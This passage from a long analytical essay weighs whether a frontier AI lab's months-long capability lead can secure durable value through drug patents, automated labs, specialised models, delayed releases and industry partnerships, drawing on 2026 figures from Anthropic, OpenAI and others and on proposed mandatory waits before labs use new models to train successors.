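The four percentages multiply to about 8%, so about one in twelve drugs that enter Phase 1 reaches the market. The trials and review alone take ten and a half years on average. OpenAI puts the whole path at 10 to 15 years, according to *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026).

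These failures are expensive. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, which covers 20 large drug companies, puts the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion in 2024. That includes spending on failed drugs. The companies' expected annual return on late-stage drugs was 7.0%, but only 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes. A lab that did this work no better than a drug company would earn a poor return.

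AI hasn't improved those figures yet. Deloitte thinks AI is probably one reason the cost per drug is rising. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life-sciences work, has said that AI can't shorten clinical trials, according to Dataconomy. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, is more hopeful. The Decoder reports that he thinks new models could cut development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%.

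Since Deloitte's cost estimate includes failures, doubling the success rate would cut it to very roughly $1.3 billion. But drugs fail most often in Phase 2, usually because they don't help patients enough rather than because they're unsafe. Even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if it's for the wrong target. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* describes work on the causes of disease and on finding the right patients for each drug as still at an early stage.

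### What six months can secure

Six months is about 5% of a ten-year development path. If a lab gained only an earlier launch, the benefit would be modest. Deloitte forecasts average peak sales of $598 million a year for a late-stage drug, or $353 million excluding GLP-1 drugs. Half a year at that level would bring in roughly $180 million to $300 million, and only if the drug succeeds.

Patents make timing matter much more. Almost every country gives the patent to whoever files first, and it normally lasts 20 years from filing. Suppose two labs find the same molecule, and one files six months, or even two weeks, before the other. The first lab can keep the molecule to itself until the patent runs out, and the second can't patent it.

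A patent applicant has to show how to make a molecule and give a credible use for it, which in practice means some laboratory work. A list of molecules from a model therefore usually isn't enough for an application. As in the pool model, testing capacity limits how many molecules a lab can patent during its lead.

Filing very early also leaves less patent protection once the drug is on sale. If a lab files a year before Phase 1 and the drug then moves at the average pace, it reaches the market eleven and a half years after filing, with eight and a half years of protection left. American law can restore up to five years lost to trials and review, which would bring the protection left to about thirteen and a half years.

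Patent applications usually become public after 18 months. Until then, rivals may not know which target the lab chose, so a six-month lead in models could become a lead of a year or two in developing a particular drug. The lab loses this benefit if it announces the project early, as companies trying to impress investors often do.

A patent on one molecule doesn't stop rivals from making a different molecule for the same target. Amgen developed an antibody that blocks PCSK9, a protein that keeps cholesterol in the blood, and Sanofi and Regeneron together developed another. The two drugs won American approval about five weeks apart in 2015. Amgen tried to claim every antibody that attached to a certain part of PCSK9 and blocked it, though it had described only 26 by their sequences. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected those claims because Amgen hadn't shown others how to make the whole class.

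AI makes it easier to find alternatives to a patented molecule. If a follower's model can design 20 antibodies for a target in a month, the leader's patent on one of them won't stop the follower from developing another. A patent protects the leader more when only a few molecules would work.

The later drug can also be better. Novo Nordisk's semaglutide reached American patients as a weight-loss drug more than two years before Eli Lilly's tirzepatide, but tirzepatide outsold it in 2025.

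Patent rules on inventorship add another risk. An American appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor, and Britain's Supreme Court ruled similarly the next year. Companies can still patent inventions that people make with AI. Under US patent office guidance from November 2025, AI counts as a tool, and a person must have conceived the invention, meaning that they had a definite idea of the complete thing. This is easy to show when a chemist uses a model to improve a molecule, but harder when the chemist names a target and an agent returns thousands of finished designs.

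A lab can reduce this risk by having its scientists choose and alter designs, and by recording what each person contributed. But a rival may not challenge the patent until the drug is earning billions, so the lab could spend ten years on trials before learning whether its records are good enough.

Drug approval brings some protection that doesn't depend on who invented the drug. In the United States, for 12 years after a new antibody or similar drug is approved, makers of close copies can't win approval by relying on the first company's data. For a conventional small molecule, the period is generally five years. If a drug treats a rare disease, the regulator also won't approve another company's version of the same drug for the same use for seven years. A lab gets these protections only by finishing the trials, and they don't stop a rival with a different molecule.

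A patented molecule entering Phase 1 is worth, very roughly, at most $380 million. Thirteen and a half years of sales at $353 million a year come to $4.8 billion, and an 8% chance of approval reduces that to about $380 million. The true value is lower because this figure counts sales rather than profit, assumes peak sales every year, and includes money that starts to arrive only after a decade. A few months' lead would have to produce many such molecules, or unusually good ones, to compete with what the labs already earn.

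Because most drugs fail in trials, one or two are also too few to rely on. If ten independent drugs enter trials at the usual odds, a lab has a 57% chance of getting at least one approved. At Narasimhan's 16% approval rate, the chance is 83%.

### What general-purpose models can design

In 2025, OpenAI trained a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, for work with the start-up Retro Biosciences. By late 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its general-purpose models could do similar work without special training. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from 24 November, describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code.

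The first laboratory test involved small proteins that attach to a target, a common first step toward a drug. GPT-6.2 designed their three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. The protein company Onava made and tested them. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a free specialised model, reported 19%, though the two tests aren't directly comparable.

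The successes were spread unevenly over the five targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 for the easiest target, then 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. If OpenAI tested about 64 designs for each target, the success rate on the hardest was 1.6%. At that rate, a team needs to test about 190 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 26 at the average rate and 15 at RFdiffusion's rate. Testing a few dozen more proteins costs little compared with a clinical trial, so a better model saves relatively little on ordinary targets. On hard targets, it might determine whether a team has a drug to patent at all.

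GPT-6.2 did better at altering existing antibody fragments. In 182 sequences, it redesigned the parts that attach to the target, and 70% of the sequences worked. In a separate test on fragments of five antibody drugs, 66% of 272 new versions still attached to their targets.

OpenAI's newest internal model also outperformed its released model, GPT-6.2, on MotifBench, a computer test of designing a protein around a required piece. The internal model met the requirements in 43.7% of designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, which is free. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. So for this task, a drug company could do about as well with RFdiffusion as with the OpenAI model it could rent, while OpenAI's own scientists had a better model. According to oaoage, OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorised some of the benchmark material.

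RFdiffusion is also no longer the best free tool to compare against. In October, UW Medicine announced an open-source model that it says surpasses its predecessors on difficult designs (*Researchers achieve major advance in protein design*, 2026).

Anthropic had run a similar experiment in August. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude's binding proteins were as good as or better than those of leading human experts. Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets in tests by two outside laboratories, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Three months later, OpenAI got at least one success on each of its five targets. The two labs seem close here too, although they used different sets of targets.

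Attaching to a target is an early step. The protein still has to avoid other targets, survive in the body, do something useful there and cause no serious harm. Neither experiment tested all of this.

### The labs' own drug programmes

Anthropic is moving from selling research tools to developing drugs. In April it bought Coefficient Bio, an AI biotech start-up, for about $400 million. In September it announced a biology laboratory and said Claude had helped discover an enzyme system somewhat like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Mills notes that some scientists thought the finding was overblown.

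Anthropic's strangest purchase was Mithril Medicine, a drug company with one full-time employee, which it bought in July. 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) describes how the founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. Mithril is working on two rare inherited muscle diseases in which muscle cells lose their connection to the surrounding tissue. Its antibody links the two by attaching to both.

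Mithril went from an idea to early mouse results in under 18 months. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated ones. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one on the highest dose. If the groups were the same size, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the drug's favour about one time in seven, so the strength results are probably the better evidence.

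Anthropic expects to be ready for a human trial in late 2028 at the earliest. At the recent pace, around 15 more models will have led the capability index by then. Anthropic's present lead can affect what it patents now, but the lead will end long before a human trial begins.

Mithril is also weak evidence for the value of a capability lead, because Tranbarger did the work as a Claude customer and another founder could have done the same. Anthropic bought these projects, although its own models may help it find the next ones.

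The next programmes may not earn much either. Anthropic wants to work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, partly because doing so will help it build better models and tools. If so, the most valuable result of a programme for Anthropic might be knowledge of where Claude goes wrong in a laboratory. A treatment for a neglected disease could save many lives, but the patent on it could still add very little to *A*, the value of what the lab holds after its lead ends.

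Anthropic announced results from six partners on 27 October. The fullest account is by 龙, in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. Three of the partners used Claude to design or improve molecules:

- Generate Biomedicines is trying to make CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells, work on solid tumours. One new genetic instruction was about 70% shorter than the standard version, and cells that carried it made about ten times as many of the receptors that recognise a tumour.
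- Divergence Labs wants a food-allergy drug that pulls the antibody IgE off immune cells. Claude produced about 35,000 designs in a month, working almost on its own. Early screening found 3 that attached to IgE and 20 that removed it from cells, and 3 of those 20 did so better than the standard drug.
- BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010 variants of its molecules in ten weeks. Its best version held its target more than ten times as tightly, and another candidate withstood temperatures 18°C higher.

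The other three used Claude for work other than designing molecules. At Enveda, it checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents and found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus 7 they had missed. It also took 4 hours to draft a regulatory document that would normally take about three months. Bristol Myers Squibb is using it to analyse plans for early trials, and the investment firm The Column Group has used it to assess 45 target-disease pairs for a new company.

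These results come from the companies involved, and 刘 (2026), in *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？*, cautions that they can't show that AI raises the success rate in trials. They do show how a customer can save time. If Enveda's document was holding up a trial, Claude saved three months, about the length of one frontier lab's lead over another. But any customer can buy Claude, so the time it saves gives Anthropic's own drugs no special advantage.

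OpenAI has mostly kept to building tools. In April it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research. The notes site prg-sh.pages.dev lists GPT-Rosalind's score on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, as 75.1%, against 73.2% for the general-purpose GPT-5.4, so the specialised model added little there. OpenAI also has its own tests, for which outside experts wrote the marking instructions but GPT-5.5 does the marking, an OpenAI researcher told R&D World.

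In October, OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose agents track drug projects and warn of delays. Delays outside the laboratory are a problem in drug development, but software that coordinates a project doesn't give OpenAI a share of the drug.

Both companies limit who can use their strongest biology tools, since the same tools could help someone make a weapon. GPT-Rosalind is open only to approved customers, and Anthropic lets trusted institutions use its best models with looser restrictions. A lab's own scientists don't have to wait for approval, so safety rules could make private access last longer in biology than in coding. The rules could also slow the lab down, and Anthropic kept its August protein work off its most capable model.

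Isomorphic Labs comes closest to the path described in the argument. It grew out of Google DeepMind in 2021 to turn the AlphaFold work into drugs. Outsiders needed only months to build something similar to AlphaFold 2, yet Isomorphic kept raising money and signing partners long afterwards. It works with Eli Lilly and Novartis. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) reports that the company raised a record $5 billion in November 2026 and signed a research deal with Merck two days later.

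That could be a durable advantage in people, money and relationships. It is still unknown whether Isomorphic makes better drugs. In July, 虎嗅网's *AI大厂进军医药，但资本市场等不了十年* (2026) reported that Isomorphic planned to start its first trials by the end of the year. Demis Hassabis, who leads both companies, had earlier hoped to have drugs in trials by the end of 2025. The schedule slipped by a year, which is twice the capability lead this argument depends on.

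### The AI drug that is furthest along

Insilico Medicine, a specialised AI drug company, has already been through most of this process. Its drug rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico's software identified the protein TNIK as the target and then helped design the molecule. The company took about 18 months to choose a drug candidate and about 30 to reach the first human trial.

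The published Phase 2 trial split 71 patients in China into four groups. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more in one forced breath than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. With about 18 people in each group, the result justified a larger trial but didn't settle whether the drug works. Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first Phase 3 patient, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

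Insilico began the project in 2019, so the whole process would take ten or eleven years. AI saved perhaps a couple of years at the beginning, and the trials have taken about as long as usual.

Rentosertib still supports the third premise, that an early start in science can leave assets that outlast the lead. A patent filed in early 2021, when Insilico chose the molecule for development, would protect it until early 2041. AI models have improved greatly since 2021, but a rival with a better model can't sell rentosertib while the patent lasts. However, Insilico wasn't a frontier lab. It needed a promising target, a molecule of its own and enough money for years of development, but not the best general-purpose model.

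### Who keeps the money

虎嗅网 discusses an argument from *The Wall Street Journal* that large drug companies, rather than the AI labs, will gain most. These companies already have most of what is needed after discovery, including experience running trials, dealing with regulators and selling to hospitals. They also have decades of unpublished results, including records of molecules that failed. A model can't learn from unpublished failures, and rebuilding the records would mean repeating the experiments.

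Drug companies can also rent models from several labs at once. pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect* discusses AI drug discovery as an emerging commodity. By 30 September, nine of the ten largest drug companies were Anthropic customers, and each had paid at least $100,000 over the previous year. That minimum is tiny for companies that spend billions on research. Bristol Myers Squibb uses AI to screen all its small-molecule candidates before any laboratory work and wants to cut development times by 30%, according to MedCity News.

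Ellis-Taitt notes that the early savings don't depend on a trial result, so big companies can use them immediately. An AI lab with a new molecule has to wait, because in a typical partnership the drug company pays a little at the start and more if the drug succeeds. AstraZeneca's deal with the Chinese company CSPC could be worth $5.33 billion, but the first payment was $110 million, or about 2%.

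An employee of XtalPi, which combines AI with laboratory services, told 刘 that the AI labs lack private experimental data and the facilities to make and test molecules. The employee thinks it is unrealistic for the labs to build a complete system of their own. XtalPi would benefit if the labs hired companies like it instead, but the employee's description of them seems accurate for now.

The labs reply that owning drug projects gives them the experimental feedback they lack, and that AI can help at every stage, from planning experiments to writing applications. They also don't need to own every facility, because some of the complementary assets are what Teece calls generic. Mithril managed with outside laboratories, and contract research organisations run clinical trials for a fee.

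There is also a market for molecules. Deloitte found that 61% of the late-stage drugs at the 20 companies came from outside, although these accounted for only 43% of expected sales. A lab could therefore patent a molecule, take it through Phase 2 and sell it without building a sales force. Phase 2 is where most drugs fail, so one that passes should sell for much more.

Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a frontier lab to buy a whole drug company in 2027, according to Ellis-Taitt. The lab would get the company's data, trial staff and sales channels at once. But it would pay what these are already worth, so the purchase would be worthwhile only if the lab's own models made them more productive than a rented model would.

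The drug companies currently have the stronger case. Most of the October results involve molecules that partners own or savings that customers keep. Anthropic gets only usage fees and experience from this work, unless its contracts provide otherwise.

### Laboratories that test in days

Slow tests are much less of a problem in some laboratory science. In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, OpenAI's February 2026 account of its work with Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory, received the results and planned the next round. The cost of making proteins outside living cells fell by 40%. Only 2 of 480 test plates had serious design errors, but The Decoder points out that every result came from one protein in one system.

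Several companies want to do the same for new materials. Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in 2025. Its robots are meant to make and test materials such as superconductors, with AI choosing what to try next. Lila Sciences, which covers both biology and materials, had raised about $550 million by October 2025. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain.

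If one round of experiments takes a week, a lab can complete 26 rounds in six months. If each round is a three-month mouse study, it can complete two. A typical Phase 2 trial takes longer than six months. A materials lab with week-long rounds therefore has time to use a better model, learn from the results and file patents before followers catch up.

But a materials lab's data will be easier to replace than clinical data. A rival with similar robots and an equally good model could repeat 26 weekly rounds of experiments in half a year, or sooner by running more of them in parallel, whereas more money can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. Clinical data is therefore harder to get within a short lead but protects its owner for longer, while a materials lab has to depend more on patents and secret manufacturing methods.

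Speed doesn't guarantee a useful discovery, either. In 2023 DeepMind published about 380,000 crystals that it expected to be stable. Researchers at Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, but other chemists disputed whether any of them were new. It has become easy to propose a material and fairly easy to try making it, but it is still difficult to find one that works better than what a manufacturer already uses, at a price the manufacturer will pay.

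The manufacturer's tests can then take years. A battery company has to charge and discharge cells many times, store them at different temperatures and check that a large factory can make the material consistently. A patent filed during a short lead could protect the material through that period. But if the lab has only a promising powder and a customer owns the factory, the lab will have much the same bargaining problem as it would with an untested drug.

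## Choosing how to use the lead

A lab has a limited number of researchers and chips to divide among improving its general-purpose model, serving customers, and looking for new materials and drugs. A lab that is ahead therefore has to decide what kind of model to build, who may use it, and whether to sell tools to an industry or compete in it.

### A better general-purpose model or a better specialist

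General improvements are a safer choice than specialising because they reach every customer and help the lab's own research. The usual cautionary example is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model that the financial-data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023. About half of its training text was financial, much of it from an archive Bloomberg built over decades.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before BloombergGPT was announced. In May 2023, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On ConvFinQA, a set of linked questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT did slightly better at picking out the names of people and companies. By outside estimates, OpenAI had used around a hundred times as much compute, and the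 tests mostly required general skills such as careful reading and arithmetic.

Specialised models have done better where general skill with language matters less. The free protein model RFdiffusion still slightly outscored GPT-6.2 on a design test this autumn. Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of DeepL, which sells a specialised translation model, argues that such models can be more accurate, faster and cheaper, according to Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. But on OpenRouter, frontier models lost no share in translation as they aged, so customers there may see little reason to move to a smarter one. However, OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 by only two points at data analysis, and robot-specific training has had mixed results.

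A small gain in many fields can be worth less than a large gain in one, if the large gain makes the model useful there for the first time. Suppose a correctly completed task is worth $10 to a customer and a failure costs $100 to fix. At an 85% success rate, the customer loses an average of $6.50 per task, so they wouldn't use the model. At 95%, they gain an average of $4.50. The model becomes worth using at about 91%.

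The lab can afford one of two projects. One would raise the model's success rate by one percentage point in each of 20 fields where customers already use it. The other would raise the rate from 85% to 95% in a field where nobody uses it.

| | General gain | Narrow gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 200 million, across 20 fields | 40 million, in one field |
| Extra value per task | $1.10 | $4.50 |
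| Extra value per year | $220 million | $180 million |
| Time before rivals match it | 4 months | 12 months |
| Extra value before then | $73 million | $180 million |

The narrow gain is worth less per month than the general one but more in total, because it lasts longer. The lab would collect only part of either amount, since customers keep some of the benefit. If rivals could match the narrow gain within about five months, the general gain would be worth more.

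Specialising is also closer to all or nothing than a one-point general gain, which is almost always worth something. If the training got the model only to 90%, the customer would still lose $1 on the average task, and the lab would have spent its budget for no revenue.

The example can also include BloombergGPT's problem. If general-purpose models' odds of success in the field doubled every year, they would reach 91% without any special training in about ten months. The specialised model would then have competition, though it would still make fewer mistakes. Ten months is long enough to make specialising the better choice here. At twice that pace, general models would reach 91% in about five months, and the two choices would be about equal.

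Choosing a field for specialized training is difficult. Where general-purpose models are almost useful, they will probably become useful soon without it, and where they are far from useful, it may not be enough. The best candidates are fields where general-purpose models are improving slowly for a known reason, such as a lack of experimental data, and the lab can supply what is missing.

A narrow gain is easier to copy if the lab sells access to it, because a follower who wants a single skill can distil it with particularly little compute. A narrow advantage therefore lasts longest when outsiders see only the finished molecule or robot.

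### Selling at once, waiting, or keeping the model in-house

A lab that immediately sells its best model earns money while the model is still the best. It also learns where the model fails on real work, and customers begin to build their own tools around the model.

A lab's months in the lead are valuable because prices can fall quickly afterwards. According to 凤凰网, in June 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price, and OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%. A lab that keeps a model private until rivals match it may never get to charge the leader's price.

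Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models don't need to win market share to set the price. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that contract discounts and price cuts on new versions took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. The effect is still small compared with third-quarter revenue of $17 billion.

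The argument that the best models are "too valuable to sell" starts from this pressure on prices. Big Technology suggests that a lab's best choice depends on its lead. A lab with a long lead and at most one serious rival should sell its model at a high markup. If several labs are level, each should sell products built on its models. A lab with a narrow lead, as the newsletter describes OpenAI and Anthropic, might do best to keep its top model to itself and use it to build products that nobody can build with older models.

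The newsletter admits that this would probably destroy the labs' API revenue. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also rejected the idea, saying he wants to put the technology "in everyone's hands."

The plan has another weakness, at least for software. If followers can offer an equally good model in five months, they can use it to build an equally good product. The lab would keep the customers it had won by then, but little else.

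In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert makes a less drastic forecast, that labs will keep selling their best models but release them to outside developers later. This would make distillation harder, save scarce computing capacity and let the labs concentrate on uses with higher margins. Lambert thinks the effects will be clear within five to ten years.

Some of this is already happening, for several reasons:

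- **Capacity.** Google couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity that Meta wanted to buy this spring, so it limited Meta's use, according to 虎嗅网.
- **Safety.** The Trump administration pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some models in stages, with approval for each customer. Anthropic also weakened Fable on cybersecurity tasks. The labs don't have to weaken the models that run their own products, as 龙, in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, points out in a summary of reporting by The Information.
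- **Fear of the models themselves.** In November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer thought their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Some were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only, according to Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in August that the gap between internal and public models was widening and that this made it harder for open-source developers to catch up, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*. A lab may therefore end up with a longer private lead even if it would rather sell access to its models.

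On a simple calculation, a lab appears to lose almost nothing by delaying a model's release. Suppose followers need five months to copy a model once they can query it. A lab that releases immediately gets five months of sales before the copies appear. If it first uses the model privately for three months, it still gets five months of sales, but they start later.

But other frontier labs do their own research and are usually one to three months behind, so one of them could easily release an equal model during the delay. Followers could then copy that model instead, and the lab that waited would have lost its best months of sales.

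Releasing a model while trying to prevent copying is also only a partial solution. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models, but a former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation entirely was basically impossible.

Withholding a model can be expensive. If keeping its best model private for a quarter cost Anthropic a fifth of its revenue, it would lose $3.4 billion. A patented molecule entering its first human trial is worth at most about $380 million on the earlier estimate, so Anthropic would need at least nine extra molecules to make up for the loss. The cost could be lower, because customers might keep buying the previous model and Anthropic could use the spare chips for research.

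A sensible delay before selling the model is therefore about as long as the lab needs to secure an advantage. In mathematics, a week or two of private use might secure most of the easy results. In drug discovery, a lab might want a few months to design molecules, test them and file patents. Selling the model afterwards wouldn't weaken those patents. A robot takes years to develop, so a delay of three months would secure very little.

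### Supplying an industry, partnering with it or entering it

An AI lab that sells its model to every drug company or robot maker is like a shopping-centre owner, who usually rents space to shops instead of running them. The shopkeepers know their trades better, and the owner collects rent from all of them. The lab likewise gets paid whichever customer succeeds, but it receives only a small part of the value of a great discovery.

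A lab that enters the industry can keep more of that value, but it also becomes a rival to its customers. The design company Canva buys models from Anthropic and now competes with Anthropic's own design product. The legal AI company Harvey and the coding company Cursor have begun training their own models, according to 龙. If a lab had its own drug programme, a drug company might also stop sharing records of its failed experiments, which are among the things the lab most needs.

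Anthropic could lose a lot of revenue by angering its customers. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimates that roughly 80% of its revenue comes from businesses. By April, more than 1,000 customers were each spending at an annual rate of over $1 million. The analyst calls the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", so many of those customers could presumably leave without breaking a contract.

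Competition law is another risk, especially for a lab that withholds a model from its competitors. 龙 warns that Anthropic, as the leading seller of API access, would face large antitrust investigations if it did this. American courts generally let a company choose its customers. But in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against a ski company that had ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival. Cutting off existing customers may therefore be riskier than never selling them the model.

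A lab also has to be careful about how it uses what it learns from customers. In 2022, Amazon promised the European Commission that it wouldn't use independent sellers' private data to compete against them. A lab that studied drug companies' queries before choosing its own targets could face similar regulatory scrutiny and breach its contracts.

Partnership avoids some of these problems. The partner brings expertise, equipment and customers, and the lab provides its model in return for a share of the result. But a partner can leave once it has learned enough, as Figure left OpenAI, or bring in another lab when the contract ends. The lab should therefore secure a lasting share, such as part-ownership of a patent, while it still has the better model. Exclusive partnerships also bring back the conflict with customers, because every other company in the industry has to buy from someone else.

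Any new business also has to be big enough to matter. Anthropic published its finances in October and November 2026, before and during its initial public offering. The figures below come from Nolan's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

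| Anthropic's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue, same quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion |
| Spending commitments, mostly computing and infrastructure | $895.4 billion |
| Part of those commitments due within 12 months | $70 billion |
| Further estimated computing payments, not in that total | $150–175 billion |
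| Cash, short-term investments and available credit | $146.6 billion |

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the $70 billion of commitments due in that time, so it needs growth soon. Its revenue grew by 47% in that quarter alone, and it may be able to meet the commitments, but a drug that reaches patients in 2038 would come too late to help pay for them.

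Sales of a successful drug would also be small compared with Anthropic's revenue. Deloitte forecast average peak sales of $353 million a year, excluding obesity and diabetes drugs. Anthropic takes in that much in about two days. If a partner sold the drug and paid Anthropic a 10% royalty, a year's royalties would equal less than five hours of Anthropic's current revenue.

Robots could bring in more, but only in very large numbers. Suppose each robot worked 5,000 hours a year and made the lab $5 of profit an hour. To earn a profit equal to a tenth of Anthropic's $68 billion, the lab would need 272,000 robots, far more than the number of humanoids China is expected to produce this year.

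Anthropic can afford to try developing a drug. The average cost is $2.67 billion, including failures, and would be spread over a decade. That is under 2% of Anthropic's available money. Computing is scarcer for the company than cash. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost far more than its long-term ones. A drug or robotics programme that needs a lot of computing has to compete with customers who would pay for the same chips today.

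Anthropic's outside shareholders can't easily stop a slow project. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' profits against its public mission, and it could pursue a treatment that does a great deal of good but earns very little.

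But Anthropic is also presenting biology as a business. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, published soon after the shares began trading, describes curing disease as part of the company's plan to keep growing. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it has "started to directly make biological discoveries with Claude". Based on the figures above, this work could matter to Anthropic's finances only if it produced dozens of average drugs, or a few as successful as the new obesity drugs.

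Supplying the industry is therefore the natural choice for now. Entering it makes more sense where the lab needs little besides its model, or where the lab would learn from the work how to improve the model for everyone else. Entering could also become more attractive if model prices fell so far that the lab had little revenue to lose by annoying its customers.

### Rules on when a lab may use its model

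Governments could take some of these choices away. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests of new models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he now also proposes a legal limit on how quickly labs use AI to build better AI. After training a much stronger model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one, and the wait could later become much longer.

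Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period may grow. Even 14 days is a change from October, when Mowshowitz read Anthropic's share-sale filing to mean that it would slow down only if the whole industry did.

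Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial". The delay could be substantial for Anthropic's place in the race, since the typical leading model has held first place for only about seven weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short for safety.

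How a required wait before using a new model affects a lab's lead depends on who has to wait. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its follower, measured at the old speed of progress, and both now work at 1.5 times that speed. The lab's new model would let it work at twice the old speed. If the lab uses the model immediately, after three months it will be five months ahead, measured at the follower's current speed. If only the lab has to wait those three months, it will be four months ahead instead. A 14-day wait would shorten its lead by about five days.

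If every frontier lab has to wait, the order among them should change much less, because a rival that finishes training three weeks later also starts its wait three weeks later. But developers the law doesn't reach, including many that publish open-weight models, could keep going. A rule that covers only models beyond the current frontier would also let followers catch up without waiting. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, which would reduce the problem of developers beyond the law's reach but not remove it.

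Some people doubt that labs will slow down at all. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that an earlier proposal for a pause had "zero chance" and that Elon Musk would never agree to it. But a wait would require much less than a pause. One person who signed July's open letter on pacing AI development, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

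A rule that made labs wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest model to build the next one could push them toward science. They could still use the model to prove theorems or design molecules during the wait, and its best private use in that period might be to make patentable discoveries.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the wait but proposes that no lab be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. A lab could still keep a model private for drug discovery, but it could not then use that model to improve its AI. Most labs would probably release their models. Rivals could then start copying them at once, and drug companies could use them to look for the same molecules as the labs.
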